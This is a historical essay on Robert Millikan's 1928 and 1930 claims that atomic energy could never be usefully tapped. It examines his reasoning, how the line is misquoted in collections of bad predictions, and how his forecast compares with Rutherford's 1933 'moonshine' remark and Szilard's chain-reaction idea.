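# Robert Millikan's dismissal of atomic energy and its use as an example of expert misjudgment

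## What Millikan said about atomic energy, and how he is quoted

Robert Millikan (1868–1953) was an American experimental physicist who measured the electron's charge, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1923 and ran the California Institute of Technology from 1921 to 1945. In September 1928, and again in an address that newspapers reported in early 1930, he told audiences that people would almost certainly never get useful amounts of energy out of the atom. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei struck by neutrons break into medium-sized pieces, a process that physicists soon named fission. The first reactor ran in 1942 and the first bombs fell in 1945. Writers have long used Millikan as an example of an eminent expert who said a technology was out of reach shortly before it arrived, and some now cite him in arguments about how far to trust experts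 who doubt that advanced AI is near.

Millikan was an eminent physicist speaking within his field. According to the memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he befriended most of the leading physicists of his day and had spent ten years at the University of Chicago before he decided to "get busy on some more serious research". That decision led to his measurement of the electron's charge. In the 1920s he turned to cosmic rays, the penetrating radiation that reaches the earth from space. By early 1930, according to the Science History Institute, there was perhaps no more eminent scientist in the United States.

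### The terms

An atom consists of electrons around a small, dense nucleus, which holds nearly all of the atom's mass. Burning coal only rearranges the outer electrons. Atomic energy, which Millikan's generation also called sub-atomic energy, comes from changes in the nucleus, which can release roughly a million times as much energy as burning the same weight of coal.

Physicists knew about this energy from radioactivity. The nuclei of a few heavy elements, such as uranium, thorium and radium, break apart on their own and give off heat. In the 1920s, physicists called the breakup of a nucleus disintegration, whether it happened spontaneously or because an experimenter had bombarded the nucleus. In many disintegrations the nucleus throws out an alpha particle, which is the nucleus of a helium atom. Millikan also talked about the reverse process, now called fusion, in which heavier nuclei form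 out of hydrogen. He called it atom-building.

A lump of radium gives off a great deal of heat in total, but it does so over centuries, and nobody knew how to speed it up. Scientists also didn't know whether common elements such as iron or oxygen held a similar store of energy.

### The hopes and fears he was answering

People hoped that atomic energy would replace coal when the coal ran out. The fears were older and more dramatic, and some came from the scientists who had worked out what radioactivity was. Frederick Soddy, an English chemist who worked with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, conjectured in 1903 that radioactivity might be able to burst a planet. *The fear of a nuclear fire that would consume Earth* (2023) recounts that astronomers since the Enlightenment had wondered whether an exploded planet could explain the debris between Mars and Jupiter, but knew of no force that could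 blow one up. Rutherford, who would later dismiss atomic power himself, reportedly joked not long after Soddy's conjecture that any "fool" in a laboratory might blow up the universe by accident.

Soddy's ideas then reached a much larger public through fiction. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) features an atomic bomb, and *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914), a review in Scientific American, traced the idea to Soddy's book *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909). Wells reasoned that radioactive substances already give off energy as they decay, so the results would be tremendous if the decay could happen explosively fast. Soddy had meanwhile become respectable, and he held a chair of chemistry at Oxford when he published *Science and Life* (1920), a collection of addresses and articles mostly from his years at Aberdeen. A cruder fear survived in the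 newspapers, that exploding a single atom would set off the whole universe like a string of firecrackers. Time magazine made fun of the "world-enders" who believed this.

People worried both that a careless experimenter might accidentally ignite the planet and that the wrong people might use atomic energy as a weapon. Millikan tended to answer these two worries together.

Millikan also had a professional interest in dispelling the fear that atomic energy could blow up the earth, because he was one of the best-known public defenders of science in America. Religious and literary critics had been attacking the prestige of science throughout the 1920s, as the historian Daniel Kevles describes in *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's* (1978). In 1927 the bishop of Ripon, in England, had proposed a moratorium on scientific research, and the fear of such an explosion was a good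 argument for his position.

### "Available Energy", September 1928

The Society of Chemical Industry gave Millikan its Messel Medal at a meeting in New York on 4 September 1928 for his work on the structure of atoms. The journal *Science* printed his address on 28 September as *Available Energy* (1928).

Millikan was speaking to industrial chemists and wanted to persuade them that very pure physics was worth their attention. He made the odd argument that some of the most useful discoveries help by stopping people from wasting effort. The second law of thermodynamics, he said, had perhaps done more good by discouraging inventors of perpetual-motion machines than by improving the heat engine. He then offered the chemists a new discovery of the same kind. Most of the address dealt with cosmic rays and the birth of atoms, but its practical value to industry was advice about where not to look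 for power.

Millikan closed with a numbered list of the energy sources open to mankind over the next billion years. He was scathing about disintegration. He said the energy from breaking up radioactive atoms, or any others, might keep "the corner peanut and popcorn man" in business on a few street corners in the larger towns, "but that is all". The radioactive elements were too scarce to matter, and the common elements, on his reading of the evidence, had no energy to release. He thought people would probably learn to split common atoms, but that doing so would always take more energy than it released.

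He thought atom-building could supply far more energy, and that the hydrogen in the oceans would yield a "practically unlimited" amount if the process could be made to run on earth. But he believed his cosmic-ray measurements showed that it happened only in the cold and emptiness between the stars, and he concluded that there was "not even a remote likelihood" of anyone tapping it. He therefore expected the sun to be supplying all of mankind's light, warmth and power a billion years later. He referred his audience to a paper by the chemist and science writer Edwin Slosson on the coming of a "new age of coal" for the details.

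Millikan's 1928 address already included the reassurance about catastrophe. He attributed the fear to "so-called humanists" who pictured the scientist as a bad small boy playing with a fuse, and he replied that "Nature, or God" had built a few fool-proof features into the machine. He called the fear "a foolish bugaboo" and the hope of using atomic energy "a childish Utopian dream". He also admitted that the hope had been respectable and that he had shared it. "Many of us", he said, had thought that radioactivity might be a general property of matter, and had "sometimes incautiously stated" that common elements might hold stores of energy like uranium's. He presented his view as a correction that physicists, himself included, had to make because of new evidence.

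### "Alleged Sins of Science", early 1930

Millikan gave the second address as president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the country's main general scientific society. A feature headed *Sub-Atomic Energy and "Science Sins"* (1930) appeared in Science News on 11 January 1930, which points to the association's meeting over the New Year. *Scribner's*, a general magazine, printed the text in February. (He spoke from the same presidential platform again in December 1930, about cosmic rays and the Creator, and the two occasions are easy to confuse.)

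This time his subject was the reputation of science. The fullest account in the press is a report in a New Zealand newspaper, the Waikato Times, under the headline *Science Will Save Mankind* (1930). Millikan took up the accusations against science one at a time and denied nearly all of them. He answered the charge that science had made war more horrible by saying that every advance finds ten times as many peaceful uses as destructive ones, and that science was abolishing war. He also rejected the charge that machines had deadened labour, saying that a man feeding the machines in a Ford factory had an easier life than one hoeing potatoes for twelve hours a day.

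Millikan discussed atomic energy when he addressed the charge that science was "giving children matches to play with". According to this charge, mankind was weak, ignorant, sometimes vicious, and about to gain enormous stores of energy without the moral qualities to direct them. In 1928 Millikan had attributed this fear to humanists, but now he admitted that scientists themselves had made the charge. The Waikato Times did not name them, but Soddy, who had been warning of the danger since 1903, is the obvious candidate.

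Millikan's reply relied mainly on physics. He said the new evidence made it "highly improbable" that there was any appreciable amount of sub-atomic energy for man to tap. If so, it hardly mattered how childish people were. He also said that science trains people to reason calmly instead of panicking, and that the great explosions of history, including the World War, had been "mental, not physical".

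People who cite Millikan as having called atomic energy impossible overstate what he told this audience, since "highly improbable" leaves some room for error. But he abandoned that caution in the same sentence, telling those who lived in fear of a bad boy among the scientists that they could "sleep in peace", because the Creator had put "some fool-proof elements" into his handiwork and man was powerless to do it any titanic damage. A small chance of an enormous disaster is not obviously a reason to sleep well, yet Millikan treated the low probability as though it settled the matter. For an audience worried about safety, that seems a worse mistake than his forecast of energy supply, which at most would have delayed industry.

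Millikan was right that a laboratory accident would not set fire to the planet, but his reassurance about an atomic weapon proved wrong within sixteen years.

### The sentence in circulation

Collections of bad predictions usually quote one line from Millikan: "There is no likelihood man can ever tap the power of the atom." *Quote for Sept. 23, 2010* (2010), on the business website Trellis, dated it 1923. *22 Things Scientists Wish They Had Never Said*, signed "The Doc" on a popular science website, dated it 1928 and added a second sentence that mentions coal, a dream and a bug-a-boo. Neither gave a source.

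The line does not appear in the printed address, but nearly every phrase of the longer version has a counterpart there.

| Popular version | Address as printed in 1928 | What Millikan was discussing |
|---|---|---|
| "no likelihood man can ever tap the power of the atom" | "not even a remote likelihood that man can ever tap this source" | Energy from building up hydrogen into heavier elements |
| "The glib supposition of utilizing atomic energy when our coal has run out" | People had "talked glibly" of using it "when the coal is gone" | Energy from disintegrating the common elements |
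| "a completely unscientific Utopian dream" | "a childish Utopian dream" | The hope of energy from disintegrating the common elements |
| "a childish bug-a-boo" | "a foolish bugaboo" | The fear that a scientist would blow up the earth |

The popular version combines two sources of energy that Millikan had rejected for different reasons. It also applies "bugaboo", which he used for a fear, to the hope of using atomic energy, and moves "childish" from the dream to the bugaboo. It is still a reasonably fair summary of his overall view, since he thought neither source would ever amount to much. But it omits his concession that the energy from atom-building would be practically unlimited if anyone could do it on earth, and it obscures which of his statements proved wrong and when. Fission overturned the one about disintegration within ten years. The sentence closest to the famous quotation is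 about fusion, which powered the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s but still runs no commercial power station.

The wording reads like a reporter's or later compiler's condensed version of the speech. No known newspaper report from September 1928 contains it, and its origin is not established.

The date 1923 is easier to explain. Trellis headed its item "Robert Millikan, Nobel Laureate, Physics, 1923", where the year plainly belongs to the prize, but anyone copying the line could take it for the date of the remark. The error matters because it makes a conclusion drawn from new data look like a prejudice. Millikan's case in 1928 rested on measurements of atomic masses that the Cambridge physicist Francis Aston had made only the year before, and Millikan said that he and his colleagues had earlier leaned the other way.

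A third version dates the remark to 1937. In July 1983 Physics Today published a letter in which Carl Savit, of the Houston firm Western Geophysical, cited a 1937 statement by Millikan that the atom would never supply enough energy "to run a peanut whistle". In October E. Richard Cohen, of Rockwell International, wrote in to correct him, and the magazine printed the exchange as *Millikan's predictions* (1983). Cohen said that the flavour was perhaps right, but that the sentence was not a quotation, although people had presented it as one for years. He reproduced the passage about the peanut and popcorn man from the 1928 address. He also thought the true date made Millikan easier to excuse, because in 1928 nobody had yet discovered artificial radioactivity, the production of new radioactive elements by bombardment. Physicists had discovered it by 1937, and they discovered fission a year later.

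Savit did not contest any of this. He replied that he had cited Millikan only to illustrate that even very able scientists "tread hazardous ground when they make negative technological predictions", and that many other distinguished scientists would have served as well. His real subject was submarine detection. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had said that effective detection, if it was possible at all, was several decades off, but Savit preferred to believe the anti-submarine warfare specialists who expected it in the short to medium term.

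## Millikan's argument step by step, and where it failed

Millikan's case against atomic energy in 1928 had five steps:

1. By Einstein's equation E = mc², a nuclear change releases energy only if the products weigh less than what went in.
2. On Aston's curve, no element with an atomic weight below about 100 would lose mass by throwing out an alpha particle, so none can release energy that way.
3. Those elements make up more than 99% of all matter, and the radioactive elements are too scarce to matter.
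4. Atom-building would give far more energy, but cosmic rays seem to show that it happens only in interstellar space.
5. So people will go on living off the sun.

Millikan was right about the equation and the common elements but wrong about scarcity and cosmic rays. He also overlooked something at the heavy end of Aston's curve.

### Aston's curve

The factor c² is so large that one gram of mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹³ joules. Nuclear changes involve very small differences in mass, so finding out which of them release energy requires weighing atoms very precisely. Aston did this by bending beams of charged atoms with electric and magnetic fields and measuring where they landed.

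On Aston's scale an oxygen atom weighs exactly 16 and every other atom weighs close to a whole number. Aston divided each atom's small departure from its whole number by that number and called the result the packing fraction. It is about 78 parts in 10,000 for hydrogen and about 5 for helium. It reaches its lowest value, roughly minus 9, near bromine and krypton, whose atomic weights are around 80, then rises slowly to about plus 1 at mercury, whose atomic weight is about 200. Aston's 1927 measurements stopped there and did not include radium or uranium. A lower packing fraction means less mass per particle, so a nuclear change releases energy when the particles end up in atoms with lower packing fractions.

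Oxygen is a good example of what Millikan had in mind. If an oxygen nucleus emitted an alpha particle, it would turn into carbon. On modern figures, the oxygen atom weighs 15.9949 units, while carbon and helium together weigh 16.0026. The reaction would therefore need an energy input equivalent to the extra 0.0077 units, about 7 million electron volts (MeV). By comparison, burning one atom of carbon yields about 4 electron volts. Radium, by contrast, loses about 0.005 units when it emits an alpha particle, and releases nearly 5 MeV.

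This was a real correction. In his textbook of 1904, Rutherford had seen no reason to suppose that ordinary elements held less atomic energy than radium, and plenty of people still believed it in the 1920s. Millikan's cutoff of 100 was cautious, since modern masses put the threshold for alpha particles nearer 140. He had also checked his method. Millikan and Cameron, in *The origin of the cosmic rays*, the technical paper behind the address, calculated the most energy that radioactive atoms could release and found that it agreed with experiment. (G. Harvey Cameron was his collaborator at Caltech.)

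### The heavy end of the curve

To make that check, Millikan had to use the heavy end of the curve, where it slopes upward. He also said in the address that building the radioactive elements absorbs energy. Both points imply that very heavy nuclei hold more energy than medium-sized ones. But he considered only a heavy nucleus throwing out an alpha particle, which physicists had seen many times, and not one breaking in half.

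Millikan could have calculated the energy released by splitting a mercury atom. The atom weighs about 200.02 on Aston's scale, and two atoms of half its size would together weigh roughly 199.84. Splitting it would release about 160 MeV, more than thirty times the energy radium releases when it emits an alpha particle. Aston put the accuracy of his instrument at 1 in 10,000, "just sufficient to give rough first order values" of the departures from whole numbers. For mercury, that meant an uncertainty of about 0.02 units in a loss of about 0.18, which was accurate enough for this estimate.

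Apparently nobody else did this calculation either. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) surveyed four decades of discussion about harnessing the atom and found no speculation about splitting heavy elements, although physicists knew the curves well enough to see that splitting them would release energy.

They missed it for another ten years. The Russian physicist George Gamow proposed in 1929 that a nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid, and the German physicists Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker developed the idea in 1933 and 1935. All three calculated curves that were lowest at medium-sized nuclei. Stuewer (2013), in *An Act of Creation*, says the delay arose because the people who calculated nuclear masses were mostly not the people who thought about collisions. Niels Bohr, who led the work on collisions in Copenhagen, expected harder impacts to knock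 out more and more separate particles until, at about a thousand million volts, the whole nucleus exploded.

Physicists also lacked the right projectile until February 1932, when James Chadwick discovered the neutron at Cambridge. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at one element after another and found in October 1934 that slow ones often worked better than fast ones. Uranium gave a confusing mixture of radioactive products, which most physicists took for new elements heavier than uranium.

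In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann established that one of these products was barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a former collaborator who had escaped from Germany that July. She discussed the letter with her nephew Otto Frisch on a walk in Sweden, and they pictured the uranium nucleus as a drop that stretches, narrows at the waist and divides. Meitner, who Frisch said "had the mass-defect curve pretty well in her head", estimated that the two halves together would be lighter than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass, as APS's *December 1938* recounts. That mass is equivalent to about 200 MeV of energy. Frisch separately got the same figure from the electrical repulsion between the halves. When he told Bohr in January, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

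Meitner's estimate repeated the mercury calculation for a heavier atom. It is hard to blame Millikan much for missing the possibility of fission in 1928. The curve gives the energy a split would release but not a way to cause one, and even Hahn and Strassmann called their result a drastic step against all previous experience in nuclear physics. If Millikan had noticed the possibility, he would probably have dismissed it as a curiosity, because he already had a separate reason for ignoring uranium.

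### One kilogram of uranium

Millikan thought uranium too scarce to matter. His remark about the peanut and popcorn man was about right if one counts only natural decay.

A kilogram of uranium-238, the common form of uranium, contains about 2.5 × 10²⁴ nuclei. Half of them decay in 4.5 billion years, so about 12 million decay each second. Each decay releases about 4.3 MeV, so a freshly purified kilogram gives off roughly a hundred-thousandth of a watt. Uranium that has lain undisturbed in rock gives off more, about a ten-thousandth of a watt per kilogram, because radium and the other products of its decay are decaying too. Even at that rate, a kilogram gives off only as much heat in a year as burning a tenth of a gram of coal.

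Fission of the same kilogram looks very different:

| One kilogram of uranium | Natural decay, all the way to lead | Complete fission |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per nucleus | about 50 MeV | about 200 MeV |
| Total energy | about 2 × 10¹³ joules | about 8 × 10¹³ joules |
| Power | about 0.0001 watts at first, falling over billions of years | about 2.6 million watts, if spread over one year |

The totals differ only by a factor of four, but the power differs by a factor of more than twenty billion. So scarcity could not support Millikan's conclusion by itself. If someone had made uranium go through its ordinary decay in a year, a kilogram would have replaced hundreds of tonnes of coal. Millikan also had to assume that nobody could change the decay rate. He did not argue for this in the address, though he had decent grounds for it, since every attempt to speed up radioactivity had failed. But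 the equation and the curve had no bearing on this assumption, because it was about what experimenters would manage to do in future.

Fission gave people a reaction they could start and control without speeding up natural decay. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three more neutrons are released, and these can split other nuclei. If two neutrons from every fission each split another nucleus, about eighty doublings would reach every nucleus in the kilogram. Leo Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction years earlier and kept it secret. Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining one on 2 December 1942, fourteen years after Millikan's address.

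Badash and colleagues object instead that even 1% of the minable crust is a very large amount of material. This is a reasonable point, but the figure is far too high for uranium. The 1% covers all elements with atomic weights above about 100, and uranium makes up only about three parts in a million of the crust. A better objection is that an element's share of the earth's matter is the wrong measure of how much energy it could supply. An average tonne of rock holds about three grams of uranium, which would yield as much heat as eight or nine tonnes of coal if all of it underwent fission.

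Uranium scarcity was still a reasonable concern after the war. In *The Future of Atomic Energy*, DuBridge (1947), who had succeeded Millikan as head of Caltech, put the world's known reserves at only 30,000 tons. Natural decay in all of that uranium would have given two or three kilowatts, so Millikan's estimate of enough power for a few street corners was, if anything, too high. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. DuBridge calculated that using the uranium-235 from a year's output of the world's mines would add just 3% to the energy from America's coal supply.

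But reactors can also turn the common uranium-238 into plutonium, which also undergoes fission. DuBridge estimated that if engineers could make this work for all the uranium, the same year's output would be worth 3 billion tons of coal, one and a half times what the world mined annually before the war. He expected it to take 30 to 50 years for uranium to supply about as much power as the electricity then in use, and American reactors reached roughly that level in the early 1980s. They did so mostly by burning uranium-235, because prospectors had found far more uranium than anyone knew of in 1947.

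### The "birth cries" of atoms

Millikan gave fusion more space in 1928 than he gave to disintegration, although Badash and colleagues also say he ignored it. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.031 units on the modern scale and one helium atom weighs 4.003, so fusing hydrogen into helium turns 0.7% of the mass into energy. Aston had told the British Association in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed. Millikan accepted this sort of figure, but he rejected fusion as a source of power because of his theory of cosmic rays.

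Millikan and Cameron had lowered instruments into lakes to measure how quickly water absorbed the rays. They concluded that the rays came in three bands, which lost intensity at rates of 0.35, 0.08 and 0.04 per metre of water. At the lowest rate, 25 metres of water cuts the intensity to a little over a third. They assumed that the rays were photons, like X-rays but far more energetic. Using Einstein's equation and Aston's curve, they calculated the energy of the photon released if hydrogen turned into helium, oxygen or silicon in one step. They then used a formula by the English physicist Paul Dirac to predict how quickly water would absorb each photon. The predicted rates were 0.30, 0.08 and 0.04. Millikan said that the match left "no doubt whatever" in their minds that they were observing the birth of atoms.

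The match was impressive, but the theory behind it was strange. Building up an element gradually would have produced photons with too little energy, so to make silicon, twenty-eight hydrogen atoms had to come together at once in a region with almost no atoms. The technical paper conceded that the kinetics of the process were "more bothersome than the thermodynamics".

Millikan next concluded that the atoms were forming in interstellar space, close to absolute zero, and could not form in stars. The rays were as strong at midnight as at noon, so they did not come from the sun, and they arrived about equally from every direction.

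That last step was a mistake even on the evidence of 1928. Many astronomers then thought that stars shone by annihilating matter, which should have produced photons more penetrating than any Millikan had detected. He did not count their absence against the theory, because such photons would start deep inside a star, "behind an impenetrable screen of matter" that would turn them into heat. But the same screen would hide the photons from atom-building inside the sun, so the lack of rays from the sun was no evidence against the British astrophysicist Arthur Eddington's 1920 suggestion that the sun was turning hydrogen into helium.

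Arthur Compton, a former student of Millikan's and also a Nobel laureate, attacked the assumption that the rays were photons. The earth's magnetic field does not affect photons, but it bends the paths of charged particles and turns many of them away near the equator. Compton organised a survey with scores of collaborators, from the Arctic to New Zealand, and announced in September 1932 that the rays' intensity varied with latitude. Distillations' *How the First American Science Writer Found (Then Lost) God* (2019) recounts that Millikan made his own measurements, reported no effect of latitude, and argued that Compton's particles were debris that photons had knocked out of atoms high in the atmosphere. It also describes the two men's clash at a scientific meeting in Atlantic City that December, where Millikan refused to shake hands for the photographer.

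Millikan gave way slowly. Time's *Cosmic Clearance* reports that he came to recognise rays of ten billion volts at the equator and admitted that only the complete annihilation of atoms could produce them. By his own figures, the formation of a silicon atom would supply only 216 million volts. Thomas Johnson of the Bartol Research Foundation and others also found that the rays arrived unequally from east and west, as charged particles should. Cosmic rays turned out to be mostly atomic nuclei, which Millikan eventually conceded. Because the rays were not photons, the formula for photon absorption did not apply to them. The agreement between the predicted and measured numbers was therefore a coincidence, and Millikan had no evidence left about where atom-building could happen.

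There was already evidence that helium could form from hydrogen on earth. At Cambridge in 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons, the nuclei of hydrogen, at lithium. When a proton hit a lithium nucleus squarely, the two became a pair of helium nuclei and released about 17 MeV. The helium came partly from hydrogen, though the apparatus used far more energy than it produced.

Physicists meanwhile worked out that atom-building needs the opposite conditions from those Millikan had proposed. Hydrogen nuclei repel each other because they all carry positive charge, so they have to collide at high speed to combine. This requires a gas that is very hot, and dense enough for collisions to be frequent. Robert Atkinson and Fritz Houtermans calculated in 1929 that quantum mechanics would let nuclei in a star overcome their repulsion often enough to keep it shining, and Hans Bethe set out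 the main reactions in 1938 and 1939. Atom-building produces the sunlight that Millikan expected people to live on for a billion years.

### What is left of the forecast

Nuclear reactors now generate about 9% of the world's electricity, all of it from fission. Most of the rest still comes from the sun in the sense Millikan intended, since coal, oil and gas are stored sunlight and the sun drives wind and rain. So a century later he was right about most of the supply, but he vastly underestimated the energy available from disintegration.

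His forecast about fusion has held up better, even though the reason he gave for it was worthless. As late as 1947, DuBridge wrote that there was no method in sight for causing fusion on earth. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb five years later. Controlled fusion has taken much longer. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 million joules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 million joules out, the first time a fusion experiment had released more energy than reached its target. The lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released.

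Millikan lived until 1953 and did not avoid the subject. In 1947, DuBridge referred readers to the new edition of Millikan's book *The Electron* for some of the facts about atomic energy. On 30 September 1948, twenty years after the Messel address, Millikan spoke to a convention of radio engineers in Los Angeles, and their journal printed the talk as *Atomic Energy Its Release, Utilization, and Control* (Millikan, 1949). According to the journal's editor, he spoke mainly about how best to use the fissionable materials available on earth. He was no longer arguing about whether anyone could release usable energy from atoms.

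## How Rutherford's "moonshine" remark compares

Five years after Millikan's address to the chemists, Ernest Rutherford made the best-known dismissal of atomic energy. He was the world's leading nuclear physicist and head of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where Chadwick had discovered the neutron and Cockcroft and Walton had split lithium the year before. On 11 September 1933 he opened a discussion at the British Association's meeting in Leicester by reviewing twenty-five years of work on turning one element into another. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the session, he also warned that hopes of getting power from this work were moonshine, meaning nonsense.

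His reason was sound. Splitting a lithium nucleus releases 17 MeV, far more than the energy of the proton that splits it, but nearly every proton misses. Because protons are charged, they lose energy to the electrons in the target, and most stop before they reach a nucleus. Rutherford later put the success rate at about one in a hundred million. Cockcroft and Walton told the Leicester meeting that their apparatus gave each proton 700,000 electron volts. On those figures, their apparatus used about four million times as much energy as it released. Faster protons succeed more often, but each one also takes more energy to accelerate.

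Rutherford was probably annoyed as well. Badash and colleagues attribute the remark to irritation at wild speculation, since one newspaper had responded to the lithium experiment by promising an end to "irksome manual labour".

### What the newspapers printed

Reports of the remark differ. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, reproduces the London Times version, while Badash and colleagues quote the New York Times. The most familiar wording appears on Today in Science History, a website that collects quotations. New Zealanders read a telegraphed summary in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933).

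| Report | How it gave the remark | Limited to present methods? |
|---|---|---|
| The Times, 12 September | It was "talking moonshine" to look for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms" | Only by context, since he had just described proton beams |
| New York Times, 12 September | Using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was moonshine | Yes |
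| Nature, 16 September | Hopes of power from transmutation were "the merest moonshine" | No |
| Today in Science History | "Talking moonshine" applied to anyone expecting "a source of power from transformation of these atoms" | No |
| Otago Daily Times | Experiments had shown that hopes of releasing "the mighty energy of Nature" were moonshine | No |

Today in Science History credits its wording of the remark to the Times, but that wording differs from the Times text on Backreaction. The New Zealand version is plainly garbled, because it describes Rutherford splitting the atom into at least 80 constituents, apparently from confusion with the eighty-odd chemical elements.

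The remark was true in 1933 if Rutherford included the condition; otherwise it was a forecast that failed within ten years. All of these versions come from reporters, so they don't establish his exact words. The context favours the narrower reading, because in Nature's account the warning comes straight after a passage on particle beams. The same account predicts that the neutron will prove "a very powerful weapon of research".

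### Szilard and the chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin soon after Hitler came to power, was in London when he read about the speech. He had not yet worked in nuclear physics, but he had read Wells's *The World Set Free* the year before. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled thinking about the report as he walked the streets and stopping for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed, it occurred to him that some element might split when it absorbed one neutron and give off two. A large enough mass of such an element could sustain a chain reaction.

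The idea of a neutron chain reaction avoided Rutherford's objection. A neutron has no charge, so it does not lose its energy to electrons and can travel through the material until it hits a nucleus. Each successful hit would also release the neutrons for the next ones, so nobody would have to use energy to produce them.

Popular accounts usually date Szilard's idea to 12 September, the morning after the speech. The historian Lisa Jardine doubts this in *A Point of View*, noting that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one, he had the idea as soon as he read the report. In the other, he fretted for weeks before it came to him in early October. Jardine prefers October, partly because Szilard said that a heavy cold had kept him away from the lecture, but she admits that this is surmise. Accounts also disagree about the street corner where it happened. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea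 of a new bomb*, an exhibit from the library that holds his papers, places it at High Holborn, while others place it at Russell Square, at the opposite end of Southampton Row.

Szilard also visited Rutherford in Cambridge to propose a chain reaction that used alpha particles and protons. Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything, and Szilard later told a friend that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office". Badash and colleagues suggest that this rebuff may have led Szilard to consider neutrons. That order of events is hard to reconcile with the story that the idea came to him suddenly on the morning after the speech.

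The patents show more firmly that Szilard had the idea by 12 March 1934, when he filed his first application. But he had no workable fuel. He favoured beryllium, because published atomic masses suggested that its nucleus would release energy if it broke up. The published mass of helium turned out to be wrong, and beryllium is stable. He also named uranium and thorium in an early application, but because they emit alpha particles. Like everyone else, he did not yet know that uranium could split in two. Some of the reactions in his final patent depended on hypothetical particles made of several neutrons stuck together.

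Szilard assigned his chain reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he had read Wells and knew what a chain reaction might mean. In late December 1938, just after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission, he nearly gave up and wrote to ask the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later he sent a cable asking it to disregard his letter.

### Whether Rutherford was hiding a fear

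The historian John Jenkin offers a more flattering explanation of "moonshine". In a passage that Backreaction quotes, he suggests that Rutherford's later denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a devastating new weapon.

Rutherford had thought about weapons. At a public meeting in February 1916, he said he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy of the atom until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930, he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, at a Royal Society party that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence. The writer Ronald Clark published that story in 1961, and Hankey confirmed it to him. The story depends on Hankey's memory of a party three decades earlier, and Badash and colleagues could not tell whether Rutherford had a real intuition or was just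 chatting.

The unconditional version of "moonshine" may misreport the speech, but most of the other evidence suggests that it reflects Rutherford's opinion. In 1922 he told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to worry, because if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He added that he slept soundly at night, much as Millikan would tell his audience to "sleep in peace". Uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had in fact sustained natural chain reactions about two billion years ago, but nobody knew this until 1972. The editors of Szilard's memoir also reprint Rutherford's statement on commercially useful atomic energy from Arthur Eve's 1939 biography of him: "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so."

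Rutherford did publicly allow for one exception. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities "if only a method could be found" of producing them in quantity with little energy, which is what a chain reaction does. Pointing this out would have been odd if he was trying to postpone the discovery. Jenkin has good grounds for saying that Rutherford saw promise in the neutron, but the idea that he had a deliberate policy of delay is conjecture.

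### Millikan and Rutherford side by side

| | Millikan | Rutherford |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 4 September 1928 | 11 September 1933 |
| Scope | Useful power from any nuclear change, for the next billion years | Power from transforming atoms, in one report only with present means and knowledge |
| Reason | Common elements have no energy to release, radioactive ones are too scarce, and atom-building happens only in space | Proton beams use far more energy than they return |
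| Confidence | "Not even a remote likelihood" of tapping atom-building, and only trivial power from disintegration | "Moonshine" |
| What overturned it | Fission of uranium, for disintegration | A chain reaction of fissions, which supplies its own neutrons |
| Years until fission | 10 | 5 |
| Years until the first reactor | 14 | 9 |

Millikan argued from the energy available in nature, and Rutherford from the inefficiency of a known method. If Millikan's premises had been true, no invention could have helped, because no machine can extract energy from a nucleus that has none available. A very long-range forecast was therefore reasonable given his premises, but the premises were wrong. Rutherford never doubted that the energy was there, since his own laboratory had measured it. His argument was correct about proton beams, and nobody has ever built a power station that runs on them. But it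 gave him no grounds for any claim about untried methods, and the neutron had been discovered a year and a half earlier.

The New York Herald Tribune printed American scientists' reactions to Rutherford's remark the next day. I. I. Rabi of Columbia University and two chemists agreed with him, but H. H. Sheldon, a physicist at New York University, refused to believe that no more fundamental principles would be discovered. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Sheldon's answer proved more accurate than Lawrence's, because although Lawrence was right to keep an open mind, better aim did not solve the problem. The Russian theorist Lev Landau came closest to the eventual solution in 1934, when he said that getting atomic energy with charged particles looked like science fiction, but that "one is all set" if somebody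 finds a reaction in which neutrons release more neutrons.

Millikan's and Rutherford's failures were not independent. Rutherford was not just repeating Millikan's argument, but the same discovery overturned both arguments. Both men had missed it because physicists had only ever seen nuclei throw out small pieces. Badash and colleagues found that even the optimists hoped only for improvements to known processes. The two men also belonged to a small research community that shared its data. Aston, for example, worked in Rutherford's laboratory when he measured the masses that Millikan used in his argument.

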